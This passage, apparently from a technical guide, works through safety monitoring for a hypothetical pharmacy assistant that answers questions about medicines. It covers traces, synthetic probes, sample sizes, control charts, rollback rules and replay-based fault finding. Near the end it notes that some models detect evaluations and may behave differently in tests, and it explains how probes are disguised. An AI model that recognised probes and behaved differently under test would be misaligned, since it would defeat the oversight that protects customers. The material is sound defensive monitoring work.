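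The pharmacy chain's assistant is simple enough to work through in full. The version that follows is hypothetical, including its traffic figures.

### The assistant and its safety-relevant functions

The assistant answers 10,000 questions a day about medicines. A router sends each one to a large model on the main servers, the same model on reserve servers, a small model for easy questions, or another company's model as a fallback. The reserve servers get 0.8% of the questions, or 80 a day, which is the same share of requests that Anthropic's router initially misdirected in 2025. On all four routes, the model can search an index of drug leaflets and call an interaction checker, which reads the customer's prescriptions and reports any dangerous combination with the medicine she is asking about.

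The assistant has five safety-relevant functions:

- It warns customers about dangerous combinations of medicines.
- It keeps suggested doses within the limit.
- It sends people with signs of an overdose or a severe reaction to emergency care.
- It refuses to help anyone plan an overdose, and offers crisis help.
- It admits when it could not check something.

Each of these needs a definition that a tester can apply. For the first, the answer must name both medicines and advise the customer not to combine them before speaking to a pharmacist.

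To scope the parts, the chain asks which function it would lose if each part degraded:

| Part | How it could degrade | Function weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Sends hard questions to the small model | Any of the five |
| Leaflet index | Returns an old leaflet or the wrong one | Interaction warnings, dose limits |
| Interaction checker | Reports no interactions because it could not read the prescriptions | Interaction warnings, admitting a failed check |
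| Harness | Drops an early message in which the customer said she had taken 30 tablets | Emergency referral |
| Formatter | Cuts the end of a long answer | Any warning placed there |
| Loyalty-points tool | Returns the wrong balance | None |

The chain leaves out the loyalty-points tool because the tool runs only when a customer asks about their account, the harness stops it after two seconds, and it can return only a whole number. Engineers can test this exclusion by making the tool hang, crash and return absurd numbers, then checking that the answers about medicines are no worse. The tool would have to be added to the chain if the marketing department let it also return special offers, because text about medicines, such as "20% off ibuprofen this week", would then enter the model's input.

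### Traces and component measures

A trace shows which steps produced an answer. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that develops common formats for monitoring software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define separate records for model calls, document searches and tool uses. The record of a model call has one field for the model requested and another for the model that answered, so an engineer can find requests that went to the wrong model. The conventions are still in development and may change.

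The conventions' default settings would miss the most dangerous fault in the interaction checker, which is reporting no interactions when it can't read the prescriptions. Software that follows the conventions doesn't normally store prompts, answers or tool results, because they are large and often sensitive, and it records an error only if the operation ended in one. The trace would therefore show only a successful tool call. The conventions also don't predefine an operation for routing, though companies can add their own.

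The chain therefore adds a few fields, including the route and the reason for it, the version of each leaflet, and how many prescriptions the checker read. A result of "no interactions" is probably fine if the checker read four prescriptions, but it needs review if the checker read none. None of these fields contains anything the customer wrote.

A trace covers only the steps that somebody has set up logging for. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs among the obstacles to monitoring. If a supplier runs the interaction checker, the chain's trace includes the supplier's reply but not how the supplier produced it.

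Component measures take even less work to collect. The chain can track the age of the index, the share of searches that find no close match, the share of checker calls that read no prescriptions, and the share of questions on each route. The age of the index can be misleading, because an index that a program rebuilds every night from old files is never more than a day old, though its leaflets may be out of date. A better measure is the number of leaflets that differ from the manufacturer's current version.

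All these measures can look normal while customers get bad answers. The system may retrieve the right leaflet on time, but the model may still leave out the warning because of a new instruction to be brief.

### Probes, routes and changes

To test whether customers would get the warnings they need, engineers invent customers with known prescriptions and write 300 questions that each call for a particular warning. They send these questions through the live router, index, checker, model and formatter. A program checks whether each answer names both medicines, a second model judges the advice, and a pharmacist regularly reviews a sample of those judgements.

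The chain has to report results separately for each route, because an average would hide a fault on the reserve servers. Under normal routing, only 0.8% of probes would reach those servers, so the chain would need to send 37,500 to get 300 there. Engineers therefore need a setting that forces a probe onto a chosen route. Forced probes skip the router's decision, so the chain also sends some probes without the setting and checks where they go.

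The probes run before any change to the prompt, index, model, router, checker or formatter reaches customers. They also run every day, because leaflets go out of date and a supplier may update the checker without telling anyone. The probes still miss faults that occur only in conditions they don't recreate, such as when a customer resumes a conversation after an hour.

### How many probes are enough

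Suppose the assistant normally misses 1% of the warnings it should give, and the chain wants to know if this rises to 3% on one route. Two kinds of error are possible. The chain accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it has happened, which statisticians call 80% power. By the normal approximation, the number of probes is:

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

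p₀ is the normal rate of missed warnings and p₁ is the higher rate. The constants come from the bell curve, with z₁ = 1.645 for a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate and z₂ = 0.842 for 80% power. With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.03, the top of the fraction is about 0.0944 and the bottom is 0.0004, so n is about 236, or roughly 240.

The approximation is slightly optimistic when misses are this rare. An exact calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 4.96% and a power of 79.98% for 262 probes with an alarm at six misses. Meeting both limits strictly takes 301 probes and an alarm at seven misses, because the number of misses has to be a whole number.

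Now suppose the fault affects only the reserve servers and the chain pools all its traffic. The overall rate rises from 1% to 0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 3% = 1.016%. The difference to detect is 125 times smaller, and the required number of observations grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the formula now gives about 2.4 million. At 10,000 questions a day, collecting that many would take 240 days, even if every question needed a warning and somebody could judge every answer.

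Recording the route solves most of this problem. The reserve servers get 80 of the 10,000 daily questions, so three days of traffic would include about 240 from the affected route. Forced probes would provide the same number in about an hour.

Errors by the judge also raise the number. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of good answers as missing a warning, the measured rate starts at 2.98% instead of 1% and rises to 4.94% instead of 3%:

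| What the chain measures | Normal rate | Rate with the fault | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on the affected route, perfect judge | 1% | 3% | 236 |
| Probes on the affected route, judge with 2% false flags | 2.98% | 4.94% | 556 |
| All traffic together, perfect judge | 1% | 1.016% | 2.4 million |

Large faults are much easier to detect. If the rate of missed warnings jumps from 1% to 20%, 14 probes with an alarm at two misses have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

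These calculations assume that the probes are independent. Asking the same 20 questions 15 times each gives 300 answers but little information about any other question. Even with 300 different questions, the three that fail on Monday may be the same three that fail on Tuesday. Engineers should therefore look at which probes failed as well as how many. If a probe passes every day for a month and then fails three days in a row, they should investigate even if the total looks normal.

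### From daily results to alarms

A single test suits a single change, but the chain looks at new results every day. If it used the 5% limit daily on all four routes, it would get a false alarm about every five days. A control chart reduces this by plotting each day's result against limits based on normal variation. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average. For 300 probes with a 1% miss rate, that is:

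3 + 3√(300 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 8.2

An alarm therefore needs nine misses, which would happen by chance on one route about once in 280 days. If the true rate rose to 3%, the probability of an alarm would be 55% on the first day and 91% within three days.

A slower decline could keep daily misses below nine for a long time. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart can detect such a decline by keeping a running total. Each day the chain adds the number of misses and subtracts 5.5, a value between the 3 misses it expects normally and the 9 it expects with the fault. If the total falls below zero, the chain resets it to zero. Suppose the misses on five days are 5, 7, 6, 8 and 7. No day reaches nine, but the running total goes 0, 1.5, 2, 4.5 and 6. With an alarm at 5, the chain would investigate on the fifth day. False alarms on one route would be at least 270 days apart on average.

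Both charts are too slow if the checker suddenly stops working, so the chain spreads the 300 probes over the day in 12 batches of 25 and checks each batch as it finishes. A route would have a batch with four or more misses by chance about once in two years. A batch would almost certainly have that many if half the warnings disappeared, and would have a 77% chance of it if a fifth did.

A fault in one leaflet can still leave the total number of misses under the limit. If five of the 300 probes concern warfarin and its leaflet disappears from the index, misses rise from about three to about eight, just below the limit. The chain needs a separate alarm for when all the probes for one medicine fail.

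Control charts also don't show whether the normal rate was acceptable. If the assistant was already missing 1% of the warnings when monitoring began, that rate becomes part of the chart's baseline. The chain's pharmacists have to decide whether missing 1% is acceptable, and for warfarin they may well decide that it isn't.

### What to do when a limit is crossed

Like a nuclear plant, the chain sets its performance criteria before anything goes wrong. It also decides in advance what each alarm leads to, so that nobody has to argue for a shutdown at three in the morning:

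| Response | What triggers it on any route | What the chain does |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 9 misses in a day, a running total of 5, or every probe for one medicine missed | Repeats the probes and examines the traces the same day |
| Roll back | 7 misses in the test of a change, or 9 misses on two days in a row | Restores the previous version, or moves customers to another route |
| Withdraw the function | 4 misses in a batch of 25 and again in an immediate repeat, or a rollback that does not help | Stops answering questions about combining medicines and connects customers to a pharmacist |

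The limit after a change is lower because the chain already has the change to suspect and can easily undo it. With this limit, the chain would wrongly hold back about one good change in 30, which seems acceptable.

Some alarms don't need probes. If a manufacturer adds a warning to a leaflet and the index still has the old version a day later, the chain investigates. If the checker can't read prescriptions, then whatever the charts show, the assistant should immediately tell customers that it couldn't check their medicines.

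The stronger responses can also cause harm. Restoring last week's index removes any warnings added since then. Withdrawing the function protects customers only if a pharmacist is available, because someone with a sore back who can't get an answer may take the ibuprofen anyway. The chain needs to rehearse both responses and check that its pharmacists can handle the extra calls.

### Finding the cause by replay

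Suppose one route has 12 misses in a day. The traces may show an obvious cause, such as an old leaflet in every failed answer. If several things changed in the same week, as often happens, engineers can replay the failed probes with one component swapped for an earlier version and everything else unchanged. If the warnings come back only with last week's index, the current index is the likely cause.

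*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method of this kind for AI agents. The method rebuilds the exact state before a chosen step, replaces a tool result or the model there, and lets the agent continue. A model can give different answers to identical input, even with random sampling turned off, because its calculations depend slightly on what else the server is processing. Shah therefore repeats each run and reports how often the outcome changes, with a confidence interval.

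Replay also needs a control. The 12 probes were chosen because they failed, and some of them would succeed on a second try with nothing changed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract this effect by replaying the agent's original action as a placebo. The chain could do the same by replaying each failed probe 20 times with no swap and 20 times with each swap:

| What the engineers swap | Warning given | Difference from no swap |
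|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | |
| Last week's index | 90% | 75 points |
| Last week's prompt | 20% | 5 points |
| A larger model | 45% | 30 points |

In this invented result, the index is the most likely cause. The 5-point gain from swapping the prompt could easily be chance. The larger model helped even though nobody had changed the model, perhaps because its training covered the danger of warfarin and it didn't need the leaflet. So a swap can fix the answer without identifying what broke. Canale and Soulis likewise note that their scores measure whether a correction works, not whether it addresses the earliest cause.

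*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule, under which a step is responsible if at least one replacement turns the failure into a success. This makes sense when the rest of the run is predictable. But if 15% of attempts succeed by chance, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 20 will succeed even if the replacement has no effect.

Two simultaneous faults can mislead engineers who repair one component at a time. If the assistant gives the warning whenever the leaflet or the checker works, it fails only when both are broken. Repairing either one brings the warning back, so each looks fully responsible. If the assistant needs both, repairing only one changes nothing, so neither appears responsible. Shah handles the first case with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over the possible combinations of steps. In a synthetic test with two equally responsible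 steps, the method gave them values of 0.44 and 0.45. For the second case, the chain has to swap components in pairs.

A failed search for the cause proves little, and *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in systems of AI agents, would report this as "no cause found" within the combinations tried, "never exoneration". It also lists what a company must save to make replay possible, including the random seed, the sampling settings, the exact model version and every tool response.

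Saved tool responses prevent a replay from repeating real actions, such as ordering a prescription. But if a swapped-in model searches the index with different words, there is no saved response to use, so the chain also has to keep old versions of the index. Shah tested the method only on synthetic cases and left tools with real side effects out of scope, so its accuracy on a system like this one is unknown.

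### Whether a model can find the fault

Engineers might prefer to give the trace to a language model and ask what went wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes how researchers have started to automate this work, but the results so far are mixed.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which people have marked the step that caused the failure. The highest accuracy at identifying that step was 52% on short runs, which averaged 9 steps, and 39% on long runs, which averaged 29. The percentages imply that there were only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the true accuracy on long runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

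Models were better at naming the right agent, with best scores of 67% on short runs and 82% on long ones. Knowing the agent may be more useful to the pharmacy chain, which first needs to know whether to call the index team or the router team.

Better traces help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and varied how much of each trace the investigating model could see:

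| What the model could use | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and the ability to re-run the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Most of the difference came from the inputs, which OpenTelemetry omits by default. The figures for full traces also depend on the model being given the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy fell to 59.1% for the component and 26.1% for the step. This gives probes an advantage over customer complaints, because the chain knows the right answer to each probe.

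Human labels on these runs are uncertain too. Chen and colleagues' experts agreed only moderately on which step was decisive before they discussed the difficult cases. Canale and Soulis also cite the problem that always naming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. A good score may therefore require little understanding.

Canale and Soulis avoid such marks by testing whether the diagnosis works. A model reads a failed run in a simulated online shop and proposes one replacement action, and the original agent continues from there. On 62 failed runs, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. Every model failed to repair the same five runs, and the differences between models were too small to rank them.

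The chain needs to know which component degraded. None of these studies tests quite that; they mostly examine which of an agent's decisions went wrong. The chain can run its own test by deliberately breaking the index, checker and router and recording how often the model correctly identifies the broken component. Until then, a model's diagnosis is best used to decide which component to swap first. If the diagnosis is wrong, the chain has to run an extra replay, but acting on it without a replay could mean rolling back the wrong component while customers still miss their warnings.

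A more modest use of automation is to check each trace against fixed rules. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes AgentRx, in which a model writes rules that a correct run should satisfy, and a judge model receives a list of the steps that broke them. The chain's pharmacists could write some of these rules themselves, such as one requiring the answer to name both medicines whenever the checker reports an interaction. A program can apply that rule to every real conversation without anyone having to read the conversations.

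### Privacy

Questions about medicines can reveal a pregnancy, an HIV infection or a psychiatric illness. A pharmacy chain that stored every conversation to monitor safety could expose this information. Probes avoid this risk because they use invented customers, and engineers can replay the probes as often as they like.

Records of real traffic are harder to make safe. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of activity can identify a person without a name. If only one customer in a small town asked about a rare medicine at 3:12 am, the leaflet's number in the trace could be enough to identify them. The chain can round the times, restrict access and delete individual records after 90 days, keeping only daily totals. Deleting them after 30 days would be too soon, because Anthropic's misrouting lasted that long before the company deployed a fix.

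If engineers need the content, OpenTelemetry suggests storing it separately and keeping only a reference in the trace, so that fewer people can open it. The chain should use this method only for customers who agree to a review. It will then learn less about customers who refuse, who may have the most sensitive conditions. More probes about those conditions would help make up for this.

### False alarms and cost

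Staff who get too many false alarms start ignoring alarms. The daily limit, the running total and the batch limit would together produce at most about one false alarm a month across the four routes, which a small team can handle. Adding alarms for every medicine, language and type of phone would create too many, since fifty separate daily tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a day.

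The chain could use a stricter limit for each test. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 5%, detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 510 probes instead of 236. Or it could keep most of these breakdowns for investigations and attach alarms only to the ones somebody has a plan for.

Sending 300 probes a day through each of four routes adds 1,200 probes to the 10,000 real questions about medicines, an increase of 12%. At two cents per answer, this costs about $8,800 a year, probably much less than the pharmacist's time. A company whose agents work for hours on each task might not be able to afford as many probes, and with fewer it would detect only larger faults.

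Monitoring would be out of proportion on the reserve servers, which would get 300 probes a day and only 80 real questions. If one question in ten needs a warning, a rise in misses from 1% to 3% means one extra missed warning about every six days. The chain could send 75 probes a day and judge them over four days, though it would then catch a sudden failure a little later. Closing the route would be better still if the chain doesn't need the capacity. Every route adds monitoring work, and engineers should take that into account when deciding whether to add one.

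### Probes that differ from real questions

A tester writes, "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?", but a customer writes, "back killing me, ok to have 2 nurofen?" and doesn't mention warfarin. An assistant could pass every probe like the tester's and still fail many customers who write like this one. This is the most serious of the objections because good results would give the chain false confidence.

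Engineers can make the probes more like real questions by basing them on questions from customers who agreed to share them, with the personal details changed. They should keep the spelling mistakes, brand names and missing information, and place some of the questions late in a long conversation. Pharmacists can also read 50 conversations a week that customers agreed to share. With a miss rate of 1%, they would find at most one missed warning in most weeks, which is too few to estimate a rate, but they would notice kinds of questions that no probe covers.

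The model might also recognise a probe. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected evaluations, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests. An invented customer called Test User 17, who asks only about dangerous combinations, would be easy to spot. The chain should give its invented customers ordinary names, histories and harmless questions, and keep any probe labels out of the model's input.

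The probes also become less useful if engineers adjust the prompt until all 300 pass, because the score then improves more than the assistant does. The workshop participants raised this as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it. The chain could hide 100 probes from the engineers who write the prompt and replace 30 each month. It should run the old and new sets side by side for a week, because the new questions might be harder and set off an alarm even if the assistant hasn't got worse.
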